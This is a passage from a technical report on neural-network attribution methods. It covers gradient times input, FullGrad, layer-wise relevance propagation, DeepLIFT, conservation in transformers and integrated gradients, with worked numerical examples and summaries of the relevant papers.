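1. Every unit equals its bias plus the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by the unit's gradient with respect to that input. For a convolutional or linear layer this is simply the definition, since the gradients are the weights. A ReLU has no bias. It has gradient 1 if its input is positive and gradient 0 if its input is negative, and multiplying the input by this gradient gives the right output in both cases.
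2. The class score is itself a unit, so step 1 expresses it as gradient times activation, summed over the layer below, plus the score's own bias.
3. Suppose the formula holds for some layer. Step 1 lets us replace each activation in that layer with its own inputs and bias. The biases, each multiplied by its unit's gradient, join the bias term.
4. What remains is a sum over the activations one layer down. An activation may feed several units, and by the chain rule its combined multiplier is the gradient of S with respect to it. The formula therefore holds for this layer too, and repeating the argument reaches any layer.

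*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) gives a shorter proof that makes the role of the biases clearer. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor, so increasing the input by a tiny fraction t increases the output f(x) by t × f(x). Calculated from the gradients, the same increase is t × Σ (gradient × input), so this sum must equal f(x). For a network with biases, Srinivas and Fleuret treat each bias as an extra input, which gives f(x) = Σ (gradient × input) + Σ (gradient × bias).

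In the example network, both hidden units have gradient 1, so the formula for that layer reads 14 = 11 + 2 + 1. Replacing h1 with 2 × 4 + 3 and h2 with 3 − 1 gives the products for the feature maps:

| Activation | Value | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1(left) | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| F1(right) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| F2(left) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F2(right) | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Sum | | | 13 |

The bias term accounts for the missing 1. Guided backpropagation would change the gradient of −1 for F1(right) to 0 at the ReLU that produced F1. The products would then add up to 14, so the method would satisfy conservation by coincidence while ignoring a feature that matters.

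F1's products add up to 7, the same as its removal drop. F2's add up to 6, one more than its removal drop, because the gradient does not reflect the cut-off in h2.

The products also satisfy completeness here, because the only bias comes after both ReLUs and is therefore the same at the baseline. A bias inside a hidden unit can make completeness fail. If h2 had a bias of −1, the value of h2 would be 1 and the score would be 13. The gradients and products would stay the same, with the products totaling 13, and the bias term would be 1 − 1 = 0. The score with both maps removed would still be 1, so completeness would require the products to total 13 − 1 = 12.

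At x = 2, the bias term accounts for the whole output of f. Gradient times input is zero for x. The bias inside the ReLU also contributes zero, because the ReLU is off, and the outer bias contributes 1.

### How large the bias term is

Fu and colleagues measured the bias term relative to the class score on 1,000 images. It was small on average in the last convolutional layers of five standard networks, and they rely on this to derive weights for a class activation map. The term was large in the early layers of VGG-16, which makes sense because it includes every bias above the chosen layer, and an early layer has most of the network above it.

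Some of these biases are easy to overlook. Many networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts a stored average from the activations, and that average acts as a bias. Srinivas and Fleuret found that such hidden biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. Curved activation functions also create hidden biases. For example, tanh(1) is about 0.76 and the slope there is about 0.42, so gradient times input gives 0.42 and leaves 0.34 of the output unexplained.

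Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, remove the biases from every layer, which they found had surprisingly little effect on accuracy in the two areas they tested. Without biases, the output grows in proportion to the input along the line from zero, so it can't level off and its gradient stays the same. Averaging the gradient along this line changes nothing, so gradient times input equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline and satisfies both Sensitivity(a) and completeness. Sarpong and Commey are therefore too strict when they list gradient times input as complete only for linear models.

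Gradient times input can violate removal sensitivity even in a network without biases. The ReLU network for max(x₁, x₂) has none, but at (3, 1) gradient times input gives 3 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, while removing x₁ lowers the output by only 2.

### FullGrad

Srinivas and Fleuret keep the biases and give them their own attributions. Their full-gradients consist of the gradients for the input features and, for each bias, the bias times its gradient. Multiplying the input gradients by the inputs and adding the bias attributions gives exactly f(x). They call this property completeness, which is conservation in this report's terms. Including the biases also resolves the earlier conflict between conservation and Sensitivity(b). In the model that always outputs 5, the features get zero and the bias gets 5.

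A convolutional filter applies its bias at every position, so the bias attributions form a grid that can be shown as a picture. FullGrad combines these grids with the map of gradient times input to make a heatmap. It takes the absolute values of each map, rescales them to lie between 0 and 1, enlarges the map to the size of the image, and adds the results together. Srinivas and Fleuret call the heatmap approximate. It no longer sums to the output after these steps, and it leaves out the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position in the image.

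They tested FullGrad by blacking out the pixels with the lowest attributions, which changed the output less with FullGrad than with plain gradients, integrated gradients or Grad-CAM. When they blacked out the pixels with the highest attributions instead, several methods did no better than choosing pixels at random, probably because scattered black pixels disrupt the network. In a separate test, they removed the pixels with the highest attributions and retrained the network, and accuracy fell furthest with FullGrad.

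A third test deleted pixels to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3. FullGrad did poorly because its post-processing takes absolute values, which hides which pixels count against a digit. A version that kept the signs did much better on this test but worse on the first two. The good results therefore depend partly on the post-processing, not only on the exact decomposition.

The decomposition doesn't restore Sensitivity(a) for the input features, since in f at x = 2 the outer bias gets 1 and x still gets 0. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer this result to attributions that depend on the choice of baseline. But the bias attributions can be unhelpful even when the total is right. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1, x gets 10.1 and the bias gets −10, while DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives 0.1 to x and nothing to the bias. The split among biases also depends on how the network is built, since a constant of 5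 could be one bias or the sum of two.

*LibraGrad* (2024), a paper on attribution for vision transformers (image classifiers that use attention instead of convolution), describes an extension called FullGrad+, which adds the gradient-times-activation maps of every layer to the bias maps. Each layer's products already add up to the score, apart from the contribution of later biases, so FullGrad+ counts much of the score more than once. In the example network, the products would total 13 for the feature maps and 13 for the hidden units, and the bias would add 1, giving 27 instead of 14.

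### Why one number per feature is not enough

Srinivas and Fleuret justify the extra attributions with a theorem about functions made of linear pieces, such as ReLU networks. On each piece, f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of gradients and b is a constant. A saliency map gives one number to each of the D features, and the theorem concerns two properties it might have:

- **Weak dependence:** within one linear piece, the map depends only on w and b, so it is the same for every input on that piece.
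- **Completeness:** the map and the input together are enough to work out f(x). In the version with a baseline, the maps for the input and the baseline, together with the two points themselves, are enough to work out f(x) − f(x′).

This completeness is looser than the usual kind because it allows the output to be computed from the attributions in ways other than adding them up. Even so, by the theorem, no saliency map can have both properties in general.

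The proof compares the number of parameters in a linear piece, D + 1, with the number of values in the map, D. Because the map has fewer, two different linear functions must share the same map. By weak dependence, they share it at every input on the piece. Completeness would then require them to have the same output at all these inputs, which is impossible for two different linear functions. For example, x and x + 5 both have gradient 1, so the gradient doesn't determine whether the output at x = 2 is 2 or 7. A baseline on another piece doesn't help, because the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline still depends on the constants.

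The counting step needs another assumption, because D numbers could encode D + 1 if two of them were combined into one by alternating their digits. Requiring the map to vary continuously with w and b rules this out. A heatmap with the bias encoded in its digits would be useless anyway.

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness but not weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and zero otherwise. With a zero baseline, the attributions are (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). Both points lie on the same piece, where x₁ has three times the effect of x₂, so Srinivas and Fleuret find the first result counter-intuitive. But the attributions divide up the whole change from zero, and x₂ has the larger effect along the first part of the path, so the result is reasonable as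 a description of that change rather than of the inputs' effects at the point itself.

Plain gradients, deconvolution and guided backpropagation satisfy weak dependence but not completeness. Gradient times input satisfies neither in a network with biases, because it changes with the input and omits the bias term b.

The theorem doesn't apply to networks without biases, where the gradients and the input determine the output. It also doesn't apply when attributions are measured against a baseline on the same linear piece as the input, because the constants cancel. Full-gradients have both properties in ordinary networks, which the theorem doesn't rule out because they use more than D numbers, one for each input feature and one for each bias.

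## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Gradient times input satisfies conservation only when the bias term is zero. Bach and colleagues' layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead assigns the whole class score to the output unit and passes it back layer by layer to the pixels or feature maps. Each unit divides its share, called its relevance, among its inputs. The method takes a single backward pass and needs no baseline. The rule for dividing the relevance affects both its total and which features get credit.

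### The propagation rules

Let zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ be the activation of unit i times the weight that connects it to unit j. The total input of unit j, before the ReLU, is zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where bⱼ is the bias. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, the basic rule of Bach and colleagues sends unit i the amount

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ,

and a unit that feeds several others adds up what it receives from them.

In the example network, h1 contributes 11 to the score of 14, h2 contributes 2 and the bias contributes 1, and each is assigned the amount it contributes. The 11 points at h1 split into 8 for F1(left) and 3 for F2(right). The 2 points at h2 split into 3 for F2(right) and −1 for F1(right), matching their inputs to h2. The final attributions are 8 for F1(left), −1 for F1(right), 0 for F2(left) and 6 for F2(right).

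These are the same numbers that gradient times activation gave. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, point out that the two methods give the same results in any network built from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling. The basic rule therefore also fails under saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues write that LRP deals with this problem by using a baseline, but the basic rule doesn't have one.

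Under the basic rule, unit j passes on Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ) in total. When zⱼ is positive, a positive bias absorbs relevance and a negative bias adds some. With the bias of −1 considered earlier, h2 would have a relevance of 1 but pass on a total of 2. Leaving the bias out of the denominator satisfies conservation exactly. In the original example, h1 and h2 would then share all 14 points in the ratio 11 to 2, and every attribution would be 14/13 of its previous value.

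The basic rule is also unstable when a unit's inputs nearly cancel. With inputs of 5.01 and −5, zⱼ is 0.01, and a relevance of 1 becomes 501 and −500. The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to keep the denominator away from zero:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) · Rⱼ   (with −ε if zⱼ is negative).

The constant ε absorbs relevance even when there is no bias. With ε = 1, h1 passes on 11/12 of its relevance and h2 passes on only 2/3, so units with smaller total inputs lose a larger fraction.

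Bach and colleagues offer another way to stabilise the calculation, which is to treat positive and negative inputs separately and give each group a fixed weight. The positive-only rule puts all the weight on the positive group:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ⁺ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ + bⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ,

where the superscript + replaces negative numbers with zero. Only positive biases absorb relevance under this rule. In the example, h1 has no negative inputs, so it divides its relevance as before. At h2, F2(right) has the only positive input and takes both points.

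| | F1(left) | F1(right) | F2(left) | F2(right) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 8 | −1 | 0 | 6 | 13 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 1 (rounded) | 6.84 | −0.62 | 0 | 4.43 | 10.66 |
| Positive-only rule | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| Drop when this activation alone is removed | 8 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 12 |

The basic and positive-only rules have the same total, and each differs from the removal drops for one activation. The basic rule gives F2(right) one point too many, as gradient times activation did. The positive-only rule gives F1(right) zero, although removing that activation raises the score from 14 to 15. If the baseline is the same input with F1(right) set to zero, this violates Sensitivity(a). A correct total doesn't prevent the violation, because the rule cancels a point against F1(right) with a point for F2(right).

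### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, passes back changes from a reference input instead of the values themselves. In a linear layer, an input's contribution is its change times its weight. Biases drop out because they are the same for both inputs. At a ReLU, the simpler version of the method, called the Rescale rule, multiplies each contribution by the ratio

(change in the ReLU's output) / (change in the ReLU's input).

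This ratio replaces the gradient, and it is nonzero whenever the ReLU's output has changed, even if the ReLU's gradient is zero at the new input. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), going from x = 0 to x = 2 changes the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 1/2. The attribution of x is 2 × (−1) × 1/2 × (−1) = 1, which equals the whole change in the function's output.

With zero activations as the reference, both ratios in the example network are 1, and the Rescale rule again gives 8, −1, 0 and 6. The Rescale rule differs from the basic rule if h2 has a bias of −1. The input of h2 then goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its ratio is 1/2. This halves the contributions of F2(right) and F1(right) at h2 to 1.5 and −0.5. The total is 12, as completeness requires.

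Shrikumar and colleagues also propose a more elaborate rule, RevealCancel, which groups a ReLU's inputs into positive and negative and averages each group's effect over the two orders in which the groups can be added. At h2 in the original network, the positive input of 3 raises the output by 3 if added first and by 2 if added second, so F2(right) gets 2.5 there. The negative input lowers the output by 0 if added first and by 1 if added second, so F1(right) gets −0.5. The totals for the two feature maps are 7.5 and 5.5, which equal their Shapley values. In larger networks the totals only approximate the Shapley values, because the rule averages over orders separately at each unit.

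### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues reject both LRP and DeepLIFT because these methods can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function, which violates implementation invariance. A heatmap can then depend on details that don't affect predictions, such as which of two equivalent sets of weights training produced.

Their counterexample consists of these two networks:

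A = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner parts differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output 0. At the input (3, 1), both output 1. With a reference of (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives x₁ and x₂ attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in network A, but 2 and −1 in network B. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both.

The difference comes from the constant 1, which acts as a threshold. In network A, the threshold takes effect at the outer ReLU, after the two inputs have been combined, so it halves both contributions. In network B, it applies to x₁ before the inputs are combined, which reduces the contribution of x₁ from 3 to 2 and doesn't change that of x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the chain rule does not hold for ratios of finite changes. But their formula is for a single chain of units, where the intermediate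 changes cancel and the rule does hold. The problem arises when a unit has several inputs and the same ratio has to be used for all of them.

The LRP result depends on how the bias is treated. In this example, leaving the bias out of the denominator of the basic rule gives the same numbers as DeepLIFT, which satisfy conservation but differ between A and B, violating implementation invariance. Including the bias gives 3 and −1 for both networks, because the rule then equals gradient times input, and gradients depend only on the function. These attributions total 2 while the output is 1, so this version violates conservation.

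### Do the heatmaps depend on the later layers?

A more practical objection to the positive-only rule and its relatives is that they can conserve relevance while making it hard to tell where it started. Suppose that every layer has a left and a right unit, and that each unit sends 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left, the left-to-right split is 60:40 after one layer, 52:48 after two and 50.4:49.6 after three. If it starts on the right, these ratios are reversed, so after a few layers both starting points give nearly the same result.

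Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this result. At each layer, the positive-only rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix of non-negative shares. Under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same pattern. Heatmap software usually rescales the result, which removes even the difference in scale. The last layers therefore have almost no influence on the heatmap, although they determine which class scores highest.

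The tests used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, with 200 validation images. One test compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class, using a similarity index (SSIM) that is 1 for identical images. The index was very close to 1 for the methods affected by the problem and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Another test replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. The heatmaps of the affected methods stayed nearly the same, even after some convolutional layers had random weights.

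A third test measured the loss of information directly. Sixt and colleagues put random relevance vectors into a late layer, passed them back and calculated the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction. It reached at least 0.99 for almost every modified rule they tried, including deconvolution and guided backpropagation. On the small network, the median for the positive-only rule was above 0.999999. The exceptions were the basic rule and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions influence each other through negative weights, and when the researchers removed this mixing, it lost information too.

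Practitioners often use the basic rule in the final dense layers and a rule that favours positive inputs in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, this combination made the heatmaps respond to the later layers, but mostly by brightening or dimming whole regions without changing the details. On ResNet-50, it did not solve the problem. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because the standard datasets have one object per image, so people don't compare the heatmaps for, say, a cat and a dog in the same image.

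Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, a group that includes several of LRP's developers, replied that the test with random weights is a poor way to rank methods. They give three reasons:

- **Noise does well.** The similarity index depends on how two heatmaps vary together. Random noise does not vary with anything, so a useless method can get an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps gradient methods on this test.
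- **The early layers are unchanged.** If they ignore the surface of a lake, no set of later weights can make it relevant. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. If one group of activations is at least ten times as large as another group of equal size, the chance that random weights give the weaker group the larger positive contribution is at most about 3%.
- **Skip connections preserve the output.** These connections carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores still correlated strongly with the old ones, so a faithful heatmap should not have changed much.

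Binder and colleagues also ran a removal test on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, blurring the 30 regions with the highest attributions in each image. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified influential regions substantially better than plain gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients. Binder and colleagues accept that random weights should change a heatmap to some extent, and would keep the weight-randomization test as a pass-or-fail check.

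This is a good defence against the test with random weights, but it does not cover everything Sixt and colleagues found. The comparison between classes uses the trained network throughout, and near-identical heatmaps for two classes can't show why the network preferred one of them. Such heatmaps could still do well in the removal test if they highlight regions that matter for every class. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests reconciling the findings by reading these heatmaps as pictures of the input information the network uses, not as scores for each input. On that reading, it matters little whether the values add up to the class score.

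### Why transformers break conservation

The rules above assume that each unit adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function. Transformers, the architecture of current language models, contain operations of other kinds. They represent each word or image patch, called a token, as a vector. An attention layer computes new vectors as weighted averages,

yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼxᵢ,

where the weights pᵢⱼ themselves depend on the tokens. The layer calculates a matching score for each pair of tokens by multiplying two vectors derived from them, the query and the key, and a softmax turns these scores into weights. Conservation can fail at four places:

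- **Products.** If a unit computes u × v, gradient times input gives the full product to both factors. With u = 2 and v = 3, the output is 6 and the attributions total 12.
- **Softmax.** The weights are positive even when all the matching scores are zero, so part of the output has no source in the scores, much as with a bias.
- **Layer normalisation.** This step subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling the activations leaves the result practically unchanged, so gradient times input assigns them a total of almost zero.
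- **Positional encodings.** Transformers add information about each token's position. If a method attributes the output only to the words, any relevance that belongs to the positions goes missing.

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) calculate how much relevance is lost in layer normalisation. The fraction that survives is 1 − V/(c + V), where V is the variance of the activations and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With V = 1 and c = 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 survives. For attention, they show that under a simplifying assumption the error depends on how strongly the matching scores vary with the tokens. The two are likely to vary together because the scores are computed from the tokens.

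They fix this by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. Both layers then become linear, and the basic rule applies. In code, this takes a few commands to stop gradients at those quantities, followed by ordinary gradient times input. On a sentiment classifier for film reviews and a digit classifier, the attributions then nearly summed to the output. The remaining gaps were probably due to biases. Without the fix, the totals for the digit classifier were almost anticorrelated with its output.

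To test whether the attributions had also become more useful, Ali and colleagues replaced every token with a blank and restored the originals in order of attribution, recording the average probability of the correct class as they went. On the SST-2 film reviews, this average was 0.847 for gradient times input, 0.855 with only the attention repair, 0.907 with only the layer normalisation repair and 0.908 with both. On the longer IMDB reviews, the attention repair alone lowered the average slightly, from 0.920 to 0.911, while both together raised it to 0.939. Using both repairs gave the highest average on all nine datasets, but most of the improvement came from the layer normalisation repair.

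Treating the attention weights as constants has a cost. A token that matters in some layer only because it directs attention to other tokens gets no relevance for doing so. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore pass relevance through the attention weights as well. Their rule for products gives half to each factor, so 2 × 3 = 6 becomes 3 and 3, and the total is correct. For the softmax, they use a linear approximation,

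R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ Σₖ R(pₖ)),

where zᵢ is a matching score and pᵢ the resulting weight. Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, and report that it was more faithful to the models than the alternatives.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the halving rule violates implementation invariance. At (2, 3, 4), the product x₁x₂x₃ is 24. The rule gives attributions of 6, 6 and 12 if the product is calculated as (x₁x₂)x₃, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is calculated as x₁(x₂x₃). Setting any one factor to zero lowers the output by the full 24. The paper also compares two simplified attention networks that have the same weights and differ only in the order of multiplication. Their AttnLRP attributions had a correlation of just 0.79.

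You et al. describe the AttnLRP rules as conserving relevance, but the softmax rule alone does not. When all the attention scores are equal, the rule assigns them a total relevance of zero, regardless of how much relevance the attention weights had. The missing relevance belongs to the constant term of the linear approximation, which acts as a bias.

They then compared the attribution of single words in BERT, a language model, with the drop in the output when each word was removed. The table also includes a deletion score, which is higher when removing high-attribution words changes the output much more than removing low-attribution words.

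| | Correlation with removal drops, SST | Correlation with removal drops, IMDB | Deletion score, SST | Deletion score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Rule of Ali and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Removal drops themselves | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

On the short SST reviews, ignoring the attention weights brought the attributions much closer to removal sensitivity, and most of the gain came from the middle and later layers. On the long IMDB reviews, it made almost no difference. Both versions of LRP had about twice the deletion score of the removal drops on IMDB (last row), which is a reason not to treat the drops as the correct answer. This fits the finding of Ancona and colleagues that single removals are less informative about large groups of features.

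According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the ordinary layers between them. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) finds that existing versions ignore positional encodings, and attributes relevance to positions as well as tokens. Ali and colleagues measured conservation on token vectors that already included the position, so their totals could look right without separating a word's effect from that of its place in the sentence.

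*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies layer-wise relevance propagation to models that take both images and text. It uses separate rules for the softmax and the attention products, and passes relevance through normalisation layers unchanged. Leaving relevance unchanged at these layers conserves the total by definition, but ignores how normalisation mixes the activations.

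*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) automates relevance propagation for any architecture by working on the graph of elementary operations that software records for backpropagation. Researchers no longer have to write code for each model, but they still have to choose a rule for each operation. If they split a product's relevance equally between its factors, as AttnLRP does, the attributions will depend on the order in which the programmer wrote the multiplications.

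## Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, needs no separate rule for each operation, because it works with ordinary gradients. To get around saturation, it uses the gradients at many points between the baseline and the input. The attribution of feature i is

aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where ∂f/∂xᵢ is the gradient for feature i. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves along the straight line from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, the points on this line are copies of the picture at increasing brightness. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the method multiplies it by the feature's change from the baseline.

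In the example network, with a baseline of zero, the inputs of the hidden units are 11α and 2α. Both are positive along the whole line, so the gradients are constant and the attributions are 8, −1, 0 and 6, as with gradient times activation. The two methods differ if h2 has the bias of −1 considered earlier. Its input is then 2α − 1, which is positive only on the second half of the line, so the average gradients through h2 are halved. The attributions then equal those from DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and sum to the correct total of 12.

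### Why the attributions add up

Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at a given point on the line. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)).

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives Σᵢ aᵢ. Integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Therefore Σᵢ aᵢ = f(x) − f(x′), which is completeness, and this holds for any baseline x′.

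Sundararajan and colleagues stated the conditions of the fundamental theorem too loosely, though, requiring only that f be continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) give the counterexample of Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so its integrated gradient is 0 even though its output changes by 1. Their repaired proof requires f to be Lipschitz, meaning that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, which is true of ordinary ReLU networks. The proof also requires f to be differentiable at almost every point of the line itself.

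This last condition fails for max(x₁, x₂) on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the function has a kink at every point on it, so the integral doesn't exist. Software still returns an answer. If it sets the gradient of a ReLU at zero to 0, integrated gradients assigns all the credit to x₂ when the function is implemented as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and all of it to x₁ when it is implemented as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). This violates implementation invariance, although the attributions add up to 1 in both cases.

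### How many steps?

In practice, one replaces the integral with a sum over m points:

aᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m.

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from earlier has a plain gradient of zero at the input x = 2. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from baseline to input and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2 and the exact attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1. With 10 steps, the sum uses the points 0.2, 0.4, …, 2, four of which lie below the kink at x = 1. If the software takes the gradient at the kink as 0, the result is 2 × 4/10 = 0.8. With 100 steps, 49 points lie below the kink and the result is 0.98.

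The exact attributions must add up to the change in output. If the approximate ones don't, the difference shows the error, even when the true integral is unknown. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this every time and adding steps if the totals disagree. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error within 5%, though a highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

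The check tests only the sum of the attributions, so errors in individual attributions can cancel. Suppose a model subtracts f(x₂) from f(x₁), and both features go from 0 to 2. The exact attributions are 1 and −1. Ten steps give 0.8 and −0.8, which sum to zero, the correct total, although each is off by 20%.

Completeness also lets people read attributions as shares of a prediction. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one molecule's score and all other pairs −3%. In a related network, atoms with different neighbours got identical attributions. This led the researchers to a flaw in the architecture, which didn't fully combine atom features with atom-pair features.

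### Other paths

The completeness proof works for curved paths too. If γ(t) is a path from the baseline to the input, the corresponding path method gives feature i the attribution

aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t) dt,

which collects the change in output that occurs while feature i is moving. The path affects how the total is divided. For x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), Lerma and Lucas show that x₁ gets the area under the path and x₂ the area above it. The straight line gives each 1/2. Raising x₁ first and x₂ second gives everything to x₂, and the reverse order gives everything to x₁. The average over such one-feature-at-a-time paths is the Shapley value.

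Both methods give 1/2 and 1/2 here. Their different paths also explain why they disagree about min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3). On the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller value, so only its gradient is nonzero and it gets the whole output of 1. On the Shapley paths, whichever feature is changed second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets 1/2.

For the same function, integrated gradients can change abruptly where the two features are nearly equal. At (1, 1.01), all the attribution goes to x₁, but at (1.01, 1) it goes to x₂. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) prove in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that such jumps can occur only because of kinks like those of ReLU and max. If the gradients change smoothly, the attributions do too.

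Sundararajan and colleagues also prefer the straight line for practical reasons. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, changing the pixels from baseline to input one at a time takes 10,000 calls to the network for a single order, and the intermediate images mix input and baseline pixels in combinations that did not occur in its training data.

### What was wrong with the uniqueness argument

The straight line has a precedent in economics. In cost sharing, f is the cost of a project, the features are the participants' demands and the baseline is no demand at all. The Aumann-Shapley method, from 1974, charges each participant the average marginal cost of their demand as all demands grow from zero in proportion, which is the same formula as integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues drew on this literature to argue that their method was special, in two steps:

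1. Path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, Sensitivity(b) and implementation invariance.
2. Integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

Both claims are false as stated. Sundararajan and colleagues based the first on a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman, who assumed that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share. But a class score can fall when a feature increases, and attributions can be negative. The theorem also concerns averages of monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction.

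Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample with the function x₁x₂, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). Their path goes through (0, 1) and (1, 1). The output stays at 0 on the first leg, rises to 1 on the second as x₁ increases, and falls back to 0 on the third as x₂ decreases. The attributions are therefore 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, even though x₂ is 0 in both the baseline and the input. This method satisfies all four axioms, but no average of monotone paths could produce a negative attribution here, because the function never decreases when either feature increases.

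They fix this by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. Only averages of monotone path methods satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and Sensitivity(b). The proof adds a linear function steep enough to make the model non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem, then uses linearity to subtract the added function's contribution.

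The second claim fails because symmetry preservation applies only when two interchangeable features have equal values in both the input and the baseline. The original proof considers the path from all zeros to all ones, where this condition holds for every pair. Lerma and Lucas point out that the proof does not cover other inputs, so a method can use straight lines where symmetry requires them and curves everywhere else.

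*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives an example of another path method that preserves symmetry. With a zero baseline, it moves each feature along xᵢ × t^(xᵢ²). For the function x₁x₂, the path is straight at the input (1, 1) but curved at (1, 0.5). At (1, 0.5), the method gives attributions of 0.4 and 0.1, while integrated gradients gives 0.25 and 0.25. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), which adapts its path to reduce noise in the heatmap, also preserves symmetry.

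### The new characterisations

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap with affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same under a change of units. For example, converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, in the input, the baseline and the model, must not affect the result. This forces a path method to use the same shape of path for every input, so a straight line from all zeros to all ones implies straight lines everywhere. They prove several results of this kind:

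| Among these methods | Only integrated gradients satisfies |
|---|---|
| Methods with a single monotone path | Symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, Sensitivity(b) and symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods with a baseline, for very smooth (analytic) models | A rule for products of powers and a continuity condition |

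The third result extends to ReLU networks if one adds non-decreasing positivity or adapts symmetric monotonicity to functions with kinks.

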